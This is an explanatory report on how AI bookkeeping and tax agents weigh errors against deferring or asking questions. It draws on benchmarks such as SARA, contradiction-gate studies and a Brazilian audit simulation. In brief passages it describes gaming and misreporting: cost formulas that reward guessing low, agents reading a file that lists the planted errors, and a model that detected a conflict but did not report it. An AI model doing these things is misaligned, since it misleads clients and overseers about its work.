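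Held entries can also distort the accounts until they are resolved. The software company Hurdlr explains in *How can I categorize transactions that I need my accountant to review* that its program leaves suspense items out of the income and expense totals, the main reports and the tax estimates. If the photographer's agent did this with the deposit, the April tax estimate would be $2,700 too low if the money turned out to be income, which the agent thinks is 95% likely. The agent can keep the entry on hold and still tell the photographer to set aside the $2,700.

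Accountants deal with this by clearing the suspense account regularly. American Express' *What is a suspense account?* quotes an accountant who recommends clearing it at the end of each accounting period, and The Writing Accountant recommends a zero balance by year-end and preferably every month. But an agent required to reach zero could do so by assigning doubtful entries to whichever account looked closest.

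A suspense account can have a zero balance while it still holds unsettled entries. For example, a $9,000 deposit and $9,000 of unexplained payments cancel out. Instead of the balance, the agent should report how many entries it is holding, their total value without offsetting deposits against payments, and the age of the oldest.

For each held entry, the agent also needs a date when it will stop waiting and a plan for what to do then. For the 200 small charges, it could ask one general question on the monthly list, ask once more a month later, and then record its best guesses. It should ask about the deposit again, separately, before the April payment. If the photographer still hasn't answered when the return is due, the agent can suggest applying for more time to file. That doesn't extend the deadline to pay, so the photographer would pay the $2,700 on time and could claim it back if the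 loan agreement turned up.

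## A tax assistant scored by penalties and the cost of deferring

Most of the costs in the examples so far have been assumptions. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) based theirs on the penalties in the tax code and on what Americans pay to file. They had language models calculate the tax in 100 invented cases, then worked out what a firm would lose if it paid for costly mistakes and deferred (sent the customer to a human expert) whenever its system gave no answer.

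### A hundred invented taxpayers

The cases come from SARA, a dataset that Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) describe in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They took nine sections of the US tax code, cut the most specialised provisions and wrote short cases to go with the rest. Most of the cases are about whether a provision applies to somebody, but the 100 that Jurayj and colleagues used are about how much tax somebody owes.

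In one of them, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, and her husband Bob earned nothing. They file separately. SARA's version of the law gives Alice a $3,000 standard deduction and two $2,000 exemptions, one of them for Bob, which leaves $32,212 of taxable income. She owes $2,767.50 plus 28% of the amount above $18,450, for a total of $6,621.

The model doesn't need to ask Alice anything because the case contains every relevant fact, but it can still misread the law or get the arithmetic wrong. SARA therefore tests a different kind of doubt from the kind raised by the photographer's $9,000 deposit, where the facts are unclear.

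Because the law is simplified, the answers also aren't what anyone would really owe. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, a presenter had it calculate the tax in a case taken from SARA and praised the result, $10,597.68, which was wrong under the real tax code. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), SARA's creators replied that they had never meant the dataset as a real-world example for tax preparation.

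### Three ways to get an answer

The simplest method is direct calculation. The model reads the nine sections and the case, then works out the tax in ordinary language.

Alternatively, the model can translate everything into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. The facts might be that Alice and Bob married on February 3, 2017 and that Alice was paid $39,212. The rules cover things like who gets an exemption and how much it is worth. A program called a solver then does the logic and arithmetic to find the amount of tax, so the model only has to translate correctly. An accountant can also read the program and find any rule that is wrong.

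In the third method, people have already translated the nine sections into Prolog by hand, so the model translates only the facts of the new case. It is also given the five most similar cases, picked by another model from the remaining 99, with their hand-made translations. This method takes much more human work before the first customer arrives, though companies that sell tax software already write similar programs.

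### Two reasons to defer

A system that uses Prolog defers if its program fails to run, doesn't produce a proper answer or takes more than ten seconds. This catches some bad translations, but a program can run and still give the wrong tax. When OpenAI's o3 translated both the law and the facts into Prolog, 90 of its programs ran, and 75 of those gave the right tax. Llama 3.3, a smaller model, wrote 44 programs that ran, and only one of them gave the right tax.

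Jurayj and colleagues also had the model attempt each case twice. The system accepts the answer if both attempts agree and defers if they don't. When the model calculates the answer directly, there is no program that can fail, so the system defers only when the attempts disagree.

Neither test depends on how much money is at stake. If two attempts at Alice's tax gave $6,621 and $6,640, the system would defer, and the firm would spend $270 to settle a difference of $19. An agent following the expected-cost rule would pick one of the two answers, but it would defer if they were $6,621 and $66,210.

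### What each outcome costs

For each case, the researchers compared the system's answer with the correct tax and charged the firm as follows:

| Outcome | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| The answer is too high | The whole overstatement |
| The answer is too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater | 20% of the understatement |
| The system defers | $270 |
| Anything else | $0 |

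The 20% is the penalty for a substantial understatement of income tax, and $270 is the IRS's estimate of what the average American spends on filing. Alice's correct tax is $6,621. If the system calculates $7,621, the firm pays the extra $1,000. If it calculates zero, the firm pays 20% of the $6,621 understatement, or $1,324.20. If it calculates $1,700, the understatement is below $5,000 and the firm pays nothing.

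The average cost over the 100 cases is the "break-even price", which is what a firm bearing all these costs would have to charge each customer to avoid losing money, before paying for the models. Always deferring gives a break-even price of $270, so a system with a higher break-even price is worse than no system.

The next table splits the published prices into the cost of deferrals and the cost of errors. Each deferral adds $2.70 to the average, and errors account for the rest. "Twice" means two attempts had to match.

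| System | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Deferrals cost | Errors cost | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 | $0 | $270.00 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $0 | $6,431.84 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, direct, twice | 41 | 17 | 42 | $113.40 | $3,358.89 | $3,472.29 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | $27.00 | $20.43 | $47.43 |
| o3, Prolog, twice | 65 | 9 | 26 | $70.20 | $7.31 | $77.51 |
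| GPT-4.1, hand-coded law | 87 | 8 | 5 | $13.50 | $234.49 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, hand-coded law, twice | 81 | 5 | 14 | $37.80 | $2.28 | $40.08 |
| GPT-5, hand-coded law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $13.50 | $2.28 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, hand-coded law, twice | 84 | 6 | 10 | $27.00 | $2.28 | $29.28 |

The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. GPT-4.1 made eight errors and GPT-5 made nine, but GPT-4.1's errors cost a hundred times as much. With o3, Prolog cut the number of errors to about a third and the average cost per error from roughly $14,600 to $136.

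A few large cases can decide a result like this. The correct answers in SARA average about $81,700, but half are below $17,401 and the largest is over $2.2 million. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's single-attempt price is $248 plus or minus $342, so one or two big mistakes may account for nearly all of the $248. SARA's taxpayers also owe far more than most people, which makes errors in their taxes look expensive compared with what an average person pays to file.

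### Why a more careful GPT-5 costs more

Requiring two matching answers reduced GPT-5's errors from nine to six but nearly doubled its break-even price. The $13.50 increase is the cost of five more deferrals at $270 each, averaged over 100 cases. Errors cost $2.28 per case before and after, so the three that disappeared had cost nothing, almost certainly because they were understatements too small to incur a penalty under the formula.

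The paper's text and table give different lowest prices. In the text, the lowest is $49.48, for a system that defers unless two attempts agree. In the table, it is $15.78, for GPT-5 with a single attempt, and none of the two-attempt systems with hand-coded law costs $49.48.

Requiring agreement doesn't correct any answers by itself, so any benefit has to come from the expert who takes over the withheld cases. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, points out that withholding answers can raise the accuracy of the remaining answers but can't increase the number of correct ones. GPT-5's accuracy on the cases it answered rose from 91% to 93%, while its number of correct answers fell from 86 to 84.

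Sethi also gives a condition for when an extra check is worthwhile, based on how often the check catches a mistake, how often it spoils a right answer and what it costs. Of the five extra cases GPT-5 deferred, a net three would have been wrong. If the expert gets every case right and L is the average loss from one of those errors, the second attempt is worthwhile when 0.6 × L > $270. L must therefore be more than $450, but the formula set it to zero.

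The cost of deferring matters just as much. With o3 and Prolog, the second attempt cut the cost of errors by $13.12 per case but caused 16 more deferrals per 100 cases, so it would save money only if a deferral cost less than $82. A firm whose accountant could settle the disputed point in half an hour might therefore want two attempts, while a firm that had to hand over the whole return for $270 wouldn't.

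### Getting the same wrong answer twice

Two attempts by one model are less independent than calculations by two strangers. When o3 calculated the tax directly, both attempts gave the same wrong amount in 17 of the 100 cases. These errors averaged nearly $20,000 each, more than the errors from single attempts. Two wrong answers are unlikely to match to the dollar by chance, so o3 probably misread the same rule both times.

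Different models may also make the same mistakes. Errors cost exactly $2.28 per case in both of GPT-5's rows and in GPT-4.1's two-attempt row, most likely because both models made the same costly mistake and repeating the calculation didn't reveal it.

Studies outside tax have found the same weakness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which 53 people had models answer difficult questions 50 times each. On a graduate-level science test, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts agreed, the answer they agreed on was wrong 48% of the time. That test offers only four options per question, so attempts are more likely to agree by chance than they would be on a tax bill. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 100 of 746 unanimous votes on medical exam questions were wrong. Training models to reason at length may not solve this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency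 Never Notices* (2026) finds that such models are wrong less often but more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

An agent can do better by checking its work with a different method. When GPT-4.1's direct calculation had to match the answer it got using Prolog and hand-coded law, it made no errors in the 47 cases it answered. GPT-5 still made five errors under the same check, but they cost only 18 cents per case. However, the two methods often disagree. GPT-4.1 deferred 53 cases, which brought its cost to $143.10, so this check suits a firm with very large returns or a cheap expert.

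An agent that uses agreement between answers as its confidence also needs to measure how often matching answers are right. For o3's direct calculations, a match raised the chance of being right from 56% to 71%. For GPT-5 with hand-coded law, matching answers had a 93% chance of being right. The agent should not treat two matching answers as proof in either case.

### What the formula rewards

The formula usefully puts mistakes and deferrals on one scale, but a firm that tried to minimise the cost it calculates would want its system to guess low.

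Suppose a system estimates a 50% chance that a customer owes $6,000 and a 50% chance that they owe $8,000. Reporting $8,000 has an expected cost of 0.50 × $2,000 = $1,000, deferring costs $270, and reporting $6,000 costs nothing whichever amount is correct. A system that calculated every tax bill perfectly and then subtracted $5,000 would have the same break-even price, $0, as one that reported the correct amounts.

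The actual law is stricter than this formula. Aileen Lam had to pay the 20% negligence penalty on an understatement that would incur no penalty under the formula. With a negligence penalty, an understatement of more than $2,250 would cost over $450, enough to justify GPT-5's second attempt if the three errors it removed were that large.

The formula also leaves out the unpaid tax and the interest on it. Ignoring the tax is defensible because the customer owed it all along, but the interest is a real cost of the mistake. A customer who has already spent the money may also struggle with an unexpected bill for thousands of dollars. However, the formula overstates the expected penalty by treating every substantial understatement as one the IRS is certain to find.

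Jurayj and colleagues charge the firm for every dollar of overpayment but nothing for a modest underpayment, so the firm would prefer to record a doubtful deposit as a loan. A guarantee that covers only penalties and interest creates the opposite bias, towards recording the deposit as income. A firm that wants its agent to report the most accurate figure has to count both overpayments and underpayments.

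The $270 cost of deferring is the biggest problem for a bookkeeping agent. It makes some sense for SARA, where the facts are complete and a failed calculation needs an expert. The IRS estimate is $270 and 13 hours, so deferring would cost $1,050 if the customer also had to spend those hours, at the $60 an hour used earlier. But a bookkeeping agent is usually unsure about one entry and can ask about that entry alone. Its expected loss from deciding alone about the photographer's deposit was $135. It should therefore ask, because the question costs $5, whereas it should stay silent if asking cost $270.

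### Where tax calculation stands now

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have done better on parts of the same dataset. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports that the best of six models came within 1% of the correct tax in 90.1% of the unaltered cases tested. Tools make a large difference on harder cases. In *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), tools for searching the law and running calculations raised the score of GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, from 30% to 60%, but lowered that of a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 34% to 11%.

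Those hard cases come from Dou, Brena and colleagues' *DeonticBench* (2026), which counts a missing answer as wrong, so guessing never lowers a model's score. The best score on the 35 hardest tax calculations was 44.4%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the failures were wrong answers and how many were missing ones. Models more often gave no answer when they translated the problem into Prolog and more often gave a wrong one when they calculated the tax directly, a difference that would matter to a firm choosing between the two methods.

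A full tax return is a harder test than a SARA case, because an error on one line carries through to later ones. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information for 51 fairly simple federal returns and counted a return as correct only if every important line matched. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.35% right, or 51.96% if each line could be off by up to $5. Many of the small errors came from applying the tax rates directly when the IRS requires people with taxable income under $100,000 to look up the amount in a table. In one return, this gave $2,789 instead of $2,792.

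By October 2026, calculation had become much more reliable. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on TaxCalcBench returns for the 2025 tax year. GPT-6 got 38% of returns entirely right unaided and 66% with web search. When it turned the tax forms and instructions into a single program, corrected that program against a separate set of worked returns, and used it for every test return, it got 100% right. The 2025 percentages are consistent with sets of 50 returns without a program and 40 with one, so the comparison may not be exact, but GPT-6's program also got all 51 returns right for the 2024 tax year.

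This is the same division of labour as in the SARA experiments, except that the model now does the coding that people once did by hand. It also removes one source of inconsistency, because a program gives the same answer every time. People make coding errors too. When Han and colleagues compared 50 pieces of Claude Opus 5.5's program with a reference version, they found six errors in the model's code and one in the reference. The reference error gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

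The study measures accuracy, not deferral, so it doesn't show how often the system should hand returns to an expert. But its 51 test returns cover only about 73% of the program's branches, the paths it can take depending on a taxpayer's circumstances. This suggests that an agent could usefully defer whenever a return takes a path that no test has covered. Doing so would flag mistakes that the program repeats every time, which a second run would miss.

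Accuracy is lower when the agent also has to find missing facts. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark, has 55 invented returns for the 2025 tax year and a simulated taxpayer who reveals certain facts only if the agent asks. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of returns, the best result of nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right most often, in 81.8% of returns. Asking questions does not lower an agent's score, so an agent that asked fifty needless questions could score as well as one that asked five good ones.

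For the photographer, a calculation program would remove most of the errors that the SARA experiments put a dollar cost on, but it would not help the agent classify the deposit. If the agent enters $9,000 of income as a loan, the program will run without failing and give the same wrong tax on every attempt, even though its arithmetic is correct.

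## Tax cases with missing or contradictory facts

The SARA cases contain every fact the model needs, and none of the facts conflict. Clients sometimes forget to mention a second job, or write "married" on one form and "single" on the next. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak altered some SARA cases so that facts were missing or contradictory, to test whether models would notice.

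The researchers started from 91 cases in which a model has to calculate someone's tax. They made 78 incomplete cases by removing a number that the calculation needs, and 108 contradictory cases by adding a sentence that negates a stated fact. The contradiction was about marital status in 49 cases, joint filing in 38, and the number of dependents (children or relatives whom a taxpayer can claim) in 21. Six models attempted each case three times. The researchers instructed them to return "null" if they couldn't determine an answer, so a model that noticed a problem could easily abstain.

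In the original version of Alice and Bob's case, the couple file separately and Alice owes $6,621. The altered version still says they file separately but adds that they file jointly in the same year. For a joint return, SARA's law doubles both the standard deduction and the amount of income taxed at 15%, so the couple would owe about $4,382. The altered case doesn't include enough information to determine which filing status is correct, which leaves a difference of $2,239.

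### A gap stops the calculation but a conflict doesn't

When a number was missing, the models abstained in 27% to 92% of cases and almost never gave the original answer. Qwen3.7-Plus, which abstained least, answered $0 in up to 47% of the incomplete cases. This is worse than abstaining because a tax bill of $0 looks like a finished calculation, so a user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

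The four models that were accurate on undamaged cases abstained on only 0% to 15% of the contradictory ones. In 63% to 76%, they gave the original answer, as if the added sentence weren't there. GPT-5 mini, for example, still answered $6,621 for Alice. That answer could be correct if the added sentence is the mistake, but the couple would never learn that there was a contradiction to resolve.

The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered without working through the problem first and did badly even on undamaged cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 43% of the cases with contradictory facts. But when it answered, its errors were about as large as on undamaged cases, so it probably abstained because of general uncertainty and not because it had detected the conflicts.

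Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number leaves a step the model can't complete, while a contradiction gives the model two values, either of which it can use to continue. The experiment can't confirm this because all the missing facts were numbers and all the contradictions were about family or filing status, so the kind of fact may explain part of the difference.

### Asking the same model to check

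The researchers then had each model label the facts in the same cases as contradictory, incomplete, or neither, instead of calculating the tax. The four accurate models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, which had calculated Alice's tax without comment, now flagged that the couple couldn't file both jointly and separately.

This suggests a simple safeguard, which Sadowski and Chudziak call a contradiction gate. The system makes one extra call to the model and withholds its answer if the label is "contradictory".

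| Model | Abstained, fact missing | Abstained, contradiction | Flagged contradiction when checking | Abstained on contradiction with gate | Accuracy lost on undamaged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
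| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 78.4% | 0 |

The last column measures correct answers lost to false alarms, when the gate withholds a correct answer to an undamaged case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score zero, but they may still have wrongly flagged undamaged cases that they had already answered incorrectly.

Running the calculation again is a poor substitute for the gate. Sadowski and Chudziak treated disagreement between a model's three attempts as a warning, but this method caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and raised more false alarms than the gate. Four of the six models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly the same each time, so more varied attempts might have caught more.

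Models show the same gap between solving and checking in maths. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, put errors and contradictions into maths problems. OpenAI's o4-mini reported the flaw in 4.0% of them when asked only to solve the problem, and in 74.2% when told to check. In one problem, a girl is said to use both a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn and 182 yards, which is half of it. DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning identified the conflict and returned to it repeatedly, but its final answer used the 182 yards and didn't mention the problem. A tax model might also detect a conflict and fail to report it.

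Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar pattern with ambiguous questions such as "Who was the president?" Most of the ten models they tested could often recognise the ambiguity when asked to judge it. But when asked the question itself, the models nearly always answered, and even those most likely to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. If bookkeeping agents behave this way, an agent given more of the photographer's records could become less likely to ask, even if those records don't settle the question.

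These are mostly older models, and none of the six in the tax study is among the strongest available now. But some newer models have the same weakness. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen models that anyone can download and run. Most could follow a chain of 128 simple deductions almost perfectly. When one premise contradicted a step in a much shorter chain, models without special training in reasoning almost never gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate", and models with that training gave it only some of the time. But the prompt didn't tell them to use that word for contradictions, so some may have noticed the conflict and read the instructions differently.

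Before it calculates anything, the photographer's agent should make a separate pass through the records just to find facts that can't all be true. This takes little extra work, and would probably catch the conflict between the cousin's text and the unpaid invoice if the model saw both together. SARA cases are only a few sentences long, so the pass may do worse when the two documents are months apart in a full mailbox. The same model also does both the check and the calculation, so it can miss the same conflict both times.

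### What a false alarm costs

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 returns contain a contradiction. A gate that catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags 2.5% of clean returns (the average across the six models) would flag about 33 returns, of which 8 would contain a contradiction.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent does after a flag. If it sends the whole return to an expert for $270 each time, as in the penalty experiments, the 33 flags cost about $8,900, and catching each real contradiction has to save more than $1,100 to justify them. If it instead asks the client one $5 question per flag, the flags cost $165, and the required saving falls to about $21. Catching Alice and Bob's contradiction is worth far more than that, because the model's expected error is about $1,120 if it is equally likely to pick either filing status.

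The gate only withholds the answer, so the agent must still tell the client what conflicts and ask about it: "One of your notes lists your 2017 filing status as joint and another lists it as separate. Which do you both want?"

### Nearly every case has something missing

The gate acts on the "contradictory" label but ignores "missing" because the checkers chose "missing" for 80% of undamaged cases, with a range of 60% to 98% across models. In the example of 1,000 returns, a system that escalated every "missing" label would ask roughly 790 clients with clean cases for more information, at a cost of about $3,950.

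The models reasonably flagged when a case didn't give someone's filing status or age, or whether they were blind, since a real return needs all of these. SARA's cases are written for readers who assume that nothing unusual applies unless the case mentions it. A human preparer makes many such assumptions too, or already has the answers from last year's return.

The "missing" label is also very weak evidence of a real gap. The checkers applied it to 95% to 100% of the cases that lacked a number, but also to 80% of the clean ones. If one case in ten has a real gap, the label raises the probability of a gap from 10% to only about 12%. Su and Cardie's models had a similar bias, and most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones.

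A better test is whether the missing fact would change the tax. The agent can calculate the return with each plausible value and compare the results. If the photographer's age is unknown but every plausible age gives the same tax, the agent needn't ask. If a missing invoice could add $3,000 of income and $900 of tax, the agent should apply the expected-cost rule. The agent should collect facts that matter every year, such as date of birth and marital status, on one short form when the client signs up.

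To ask for a missing fact, the agent must know which one it needs, and that is harder than noticing that something is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested whether models could estimate how many facts a problem lacked and then request the right ones. A model that estimated the number well couldn't necessarily identify the facts.

### Assumptions that leave no visible gap

*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies omissions that are easier to overlook than a missing number, which interrupts the arithmetic. Its 2,020 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese cover finance, accounting and tax law. In 842 of them, the researchers removed something the answer depends on, such as which accounting standards apply or how to value an asset, while keeping the question natural to read.

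GPT-5.1-mini scored 81% on the English questions when they were complete and 89% when they were incomplete. The answer key still held the answer to the complete question, so a model scored a point whenever it assumed, without saying so, what the researchers had removed. The higher score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1-mini coped well with missing information. When the researchers replaced the original answer with "none of the above", its score fell to 68% in English and 31% in Chinese.

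Choosing "none of the above" wasn't good evidence that a model understood the problem. GPT-OSS-120B chose it for 89.1% of the English questions but correctly named what was missing in only 20.7%. Fin-R1-7B, a much smaller model trained to reason about finance, did so in 42.5%. There is some reason to doubt the 89.1% figure, because Dai and colleagues report exactly the same score for GPT-OSS-120B before they changed the options. An agent that knows only that it shouldn't answer can abstain, but it can't ask its user a useful question.

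The tax models in one study often stopped when a fact was missing, while the finance models in the other usually carried on, probably because the researchers removed different kinds of facts. A model can't total income without the figures, but it can easily assume an accounting method. Suppose the photographer sends a $4,000 invoice in December and the client pays in January. Some businesses count income when they send the invoice and others when the money arrives, so $1,200 of tax could fall in either year. An agent that silently assumes one method won't get stuck, so it should keep a list of the assumptions behind each return and check the ones that affect the tax.

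### Facts that only seem to conflict

The checkers caught some kinds of contradictions much more often than others. The four accurate models caught 95% to 97% of the conflicts over filing status, 78% to 83% of those over marital status, and only 30% to 59% of those over dependents. Only 21 cases involved conflicts over dependents, so the exact figures for that group are uncertain.

But many of those misses weren't really mistakes. A typical case describes a parent with a child, with an added sentence saying the parent has no dependents. These statements conflict in ordinary speech but can both be true under tax law. The IRS's *Publication 501 (2025), Dependents, Standard Deduction, and Filing Information*, gives the example of a child who turns 19 on December 10 and is too old to be a "qualifying child" for that year unless they are a student or permanently and totally disabled. A parent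 may also be unable to claim a child who lived mostly with the other parent or paid most of their own living costs. Separated parents can agree in writing that the parent the child doesn't live with will claim the child.

Marital status can be misleading in the same way. Someone who was married until a final divorce in November counts as unmarried for the whole year. Someone who is still married can count as unmarried for head-of-household status if their spouse lived elsewhere for the last six months of the year and they meet several other conditions. A couple can also have filed both separately and jointly for the same year, because they can generally replace separate returns with a joint one within three years of the due date.

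An agent that treated all of these as errors would annoy its users, and one that dismissed them as harmless could miss a tax credit or claim one wrongly. If two facts could both be true, the agent needs the further fact that would reconcile them; otherwise, someone has to say which is wrong. For the parent, the agent should first look for the child's date of birth and address. If the records show a 20-year-old who has left school and works full time, there may be nothing to ask. If they show a 9-year-old, the agent should ask where the child lived during the year, as a paid preparer claiming a child-related credit would have to do.

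Models can help find that further fact, but not reliably. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) gave 13 models pairs of statements that seem to conflict. In one pair, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both statements are true if she buys it for her coworkers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave explanations that another model judged satisfactory for about 62% of the pairs.

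A plausible explanation can also lead an agent to decide without asking the user. According to the email, the photographer was on a family holiday on the day of the café charge. The agent might assume that the photographer met a client while away and leave the deduction in place. That is possible, but the agent has no evidence that the meeting took place, so it should still ask.

If the agent can't reach Alice and Bob before the filing deadline, it should prepare separate returns, mark the choice as unconfirmed, and tell them that a joint return could still save them $2,239. A couple can usually change from separate returns to a joint one later, but they can't change from a joint return to separate ones after the deadline. A joint return also needs both spouses' agreement and can make each of them responsible for all the tax.

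## Audit flags priced in Brazilian fines

An agent that flags too many entries wastes someone's time with each false alarm. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) puts a price on that wasted time and weighs it against the fines a company would owe for the errors an agent misses. The paper's agents check finished books, while the photographer's agent keeps them, but they face much the same choice of whether to raise a doubtful entry with a person or let it through.

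### A company year with planted errors

The test environment, malha, generates a full year of records for an invented Brazilian company, including electronic invoices, a journal, monthly account totals, scanned receipts and delivery slips, and the company's digital filings to the tax authority. It then plants errors from a fixed list of 15 types, later 19, and recalculates whatever depends on the altered entries so that a planted error doesn't cause unintended ones.

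Some of the errors are mechanical, such as a duplicate entry or an invoice that never reached the books, and a fixed program can find them by comparing records. Others take judgement, such as a private expense recorded as a business one. The cost in reais (R$) depends on the type:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Missed error in how the records are presented | 0.5% of the company's annual revenue |
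| Missed error in a transaction | 5% of the transaction, up to 1% of revenue |
| Missed judgement error | Audit probability × 175% of the amount |
| False flag | R$250 |

An unrecorded invoice incurs both the second and the third cost. The 175% is the amount itself plus a 75% penalty, and the company pays it only if the tax authority audits and assesses it. The researchers had no figure for that probability, so they tried 5%, 15% and 40%. At those rates, missing a private expense of R$10,000 has an expected cost of R$875, R$2,625 or R$7,000. The R$250 for professional time spent on a false alarm is also an assumption.

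The formula probably overstates some losses. *Lei nº 8.218, de 29 de agosto de 1991*, as the Câmara dos Deputados publishes it, sets the first two fines but halves them for companies that file digitally and comply after the deadline but before the authority opens a case. The formula omits this reduction. As written, it also applies the 175% to the value of the document rather than to the tax on it.

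### Agents against a rules program

In the first study, two agents checked the books of 30 companies, each of which had one mechanical error and one judgement error. At an audit probability of 15%, a program with fixed rules lost an average of R$9,140 per company, while the better agent lost R$12,331 and the other R$13,955. Filing the books unchecked would have cost R$24,360. Chance could explain the gap between the better agent and the rules program, but not the other agent's gap.

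The rules program had no rules for judgement errors, so the errors it missed cost more as audits became more likely. When the researchers rescored the runs at different audit probabilities, the better agent did R$5,087 worse than the rules program at 5% and R$3,329 better at 40%, though chance could explain that lead. The other agent did worse than the rules program at every probability, by R$5,417 at 5% and R$1,993 at 40%.

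The agents could open a file that named the types of error planted in each company, and most of the runs the researchers inspected had read it. The file probably helped a lot, since a different model in the same setup, tested on a later set of companies, lost R$23,987 with the file available and R$35,155 without it. The first study therefore can't show how well agents audit unaided, but neither agent beat the rules even with the file available.

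The agents could also have run the rules program themselves, and their instructions mentioned it, but in about 40% of runs they used up their 60 actions without reporting anything. For the second study, the researchers ran the rules first and counted the results regardless of what the agent did next. On clean scans, the best agent in this arrangement lost R$5,699, compared with R$15,719 for the original rules alone. When the researchers then let the rules program read the scanned text and added four rules, it lost R$108 without an agent. They had designed those four rules after looking at failures on the same companies, so the program would likely lose more on other companies. Still, an agent that beats weak rules may only be doing work that better rules would do more cheaply.

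### Nine finds and 123 false flags

The third study used 60 new companies with degraded scans. It compared running the stronger rules alone with running the same rules and then an agent that could look at the scanned pages. The agent found 9 errors that the rules had missed and raised 123 false flags.

The agent's nine finds saved about R$71,500 in expected fines, and its 123 false flags cost R$250 each, or R$30,750 in total. The net saving was about R$40,700, or R$679 per company. But the agent left 45 companies worse off, left nine better off and made no difference to six. In each of the 45, it found nothing new and raised between one and seven false flags. In the nine that were better off, its finds were worth between R$1,034 and R$13,967.

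Three companies with large finds account for over 90% of the net gain, and without them the average saving is R$52. A firm that looks after thousands of companies might accept this, because a few large finds can outweigh the wasted work on the rest. The owner of a single company would more likely spend a few hundred reais on wasted work and get no benefit.

The average saving of R$679 may also be luck. In 10,000 random draws of 60 companies from the sample, with repeats allowed, the middle 95% of the averages ran from a loss of R$95 to a saving of R$1,609. A draw that leaves out the companies with large finds can easily come out negative. A second method puts the low end of the range just above zero, so it's unclear whether the difference is statistically significant.

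The result depends even more on the price of a false flag. If R$71,500 of savings has to pay for 123 of them, each can cost at most R$581. The same calculation gives a break-even price for the other audit probabilities:

| Audit probability | Average saving at R$250 per false flag | Average saving at R$1,500 | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −R$33 | −R$2,595 | R$234 |
| 15% | R$679 | −R$1,883 | R$581 |
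| 40% | R$2,460 | −R$103 | R$1,450 |

Only the R$2,460 saving and the two largest losses are too big for chance to explain.

Only about one in 15 of the agent's extra flags was right. At R$250 of wasted work per false flag, that comes to roughly R$3,400 for each real find. If the agent had been given this error rate, it should have left out any item with less than R$3,400 at stake. Some of the over-flagging may come from the instructions, which told the agent that a rejected finding carried no penalty. Nobody checked the 123 false flags by hand, and a few may have been sensible questions about odd-looking invented records.

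The study is exploratory by the researchers' own preregistered standard, which required their answer-checking program to confirm every planted error. It confirmed 121 of 123. They also tested only one inexpensive model, GLM-5.3 Flash, once per company, and did not compare it with human accountants. Both researchers list Avenza Cloud as their affiliation. Caio Theodoro works on a commercial AI gateway, and the paper states that the study uses nothing from it.

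### Fixed checks first

Most of the rules' misses in the third study occurred because the software that turns scans into text had garbled the page. When the researchers used the auditing agent's model only to transcribe each page, then applied the rules to its transcripts, the average loss was R$682, compared with R$3,835 for the rules plus the agent. The loss was lower with transcription in 54 companies and equal in the other 6. Transcription also led to 11 more real finds and 138 fewer false flags, so the loss is lower whatever a false flag costs.

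The margin would probably be smaller on real books. The noise in these scans is artificial, and the model read them easily despite it. The rules also share a list of keywords with the program that plants the errors, so they were bound to work well on perfect text.

The order of work would be similar for the photographer. Without asking the photographer anything, fixed checks can go through every entry and find duplicate charges, gaps in the invoice numbers, and a deposit that equals an unpaid invoice to the dollar. The agent can then ask about what those checks can't settle, such as whether the $9,000 was a loan.

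### Documents the rules had never seen

Fixed rules are weakest when a document doesn't look the way their writer expected. Theodoro and Theodoro tested this on clean scans from 30 companies, whose documents they reworded after freezing the rules. The agent, which started from the original, weaker rules, lost R$7,912 per company, while the stronger rules alone lost R$15,426, a difference too large to be chance.

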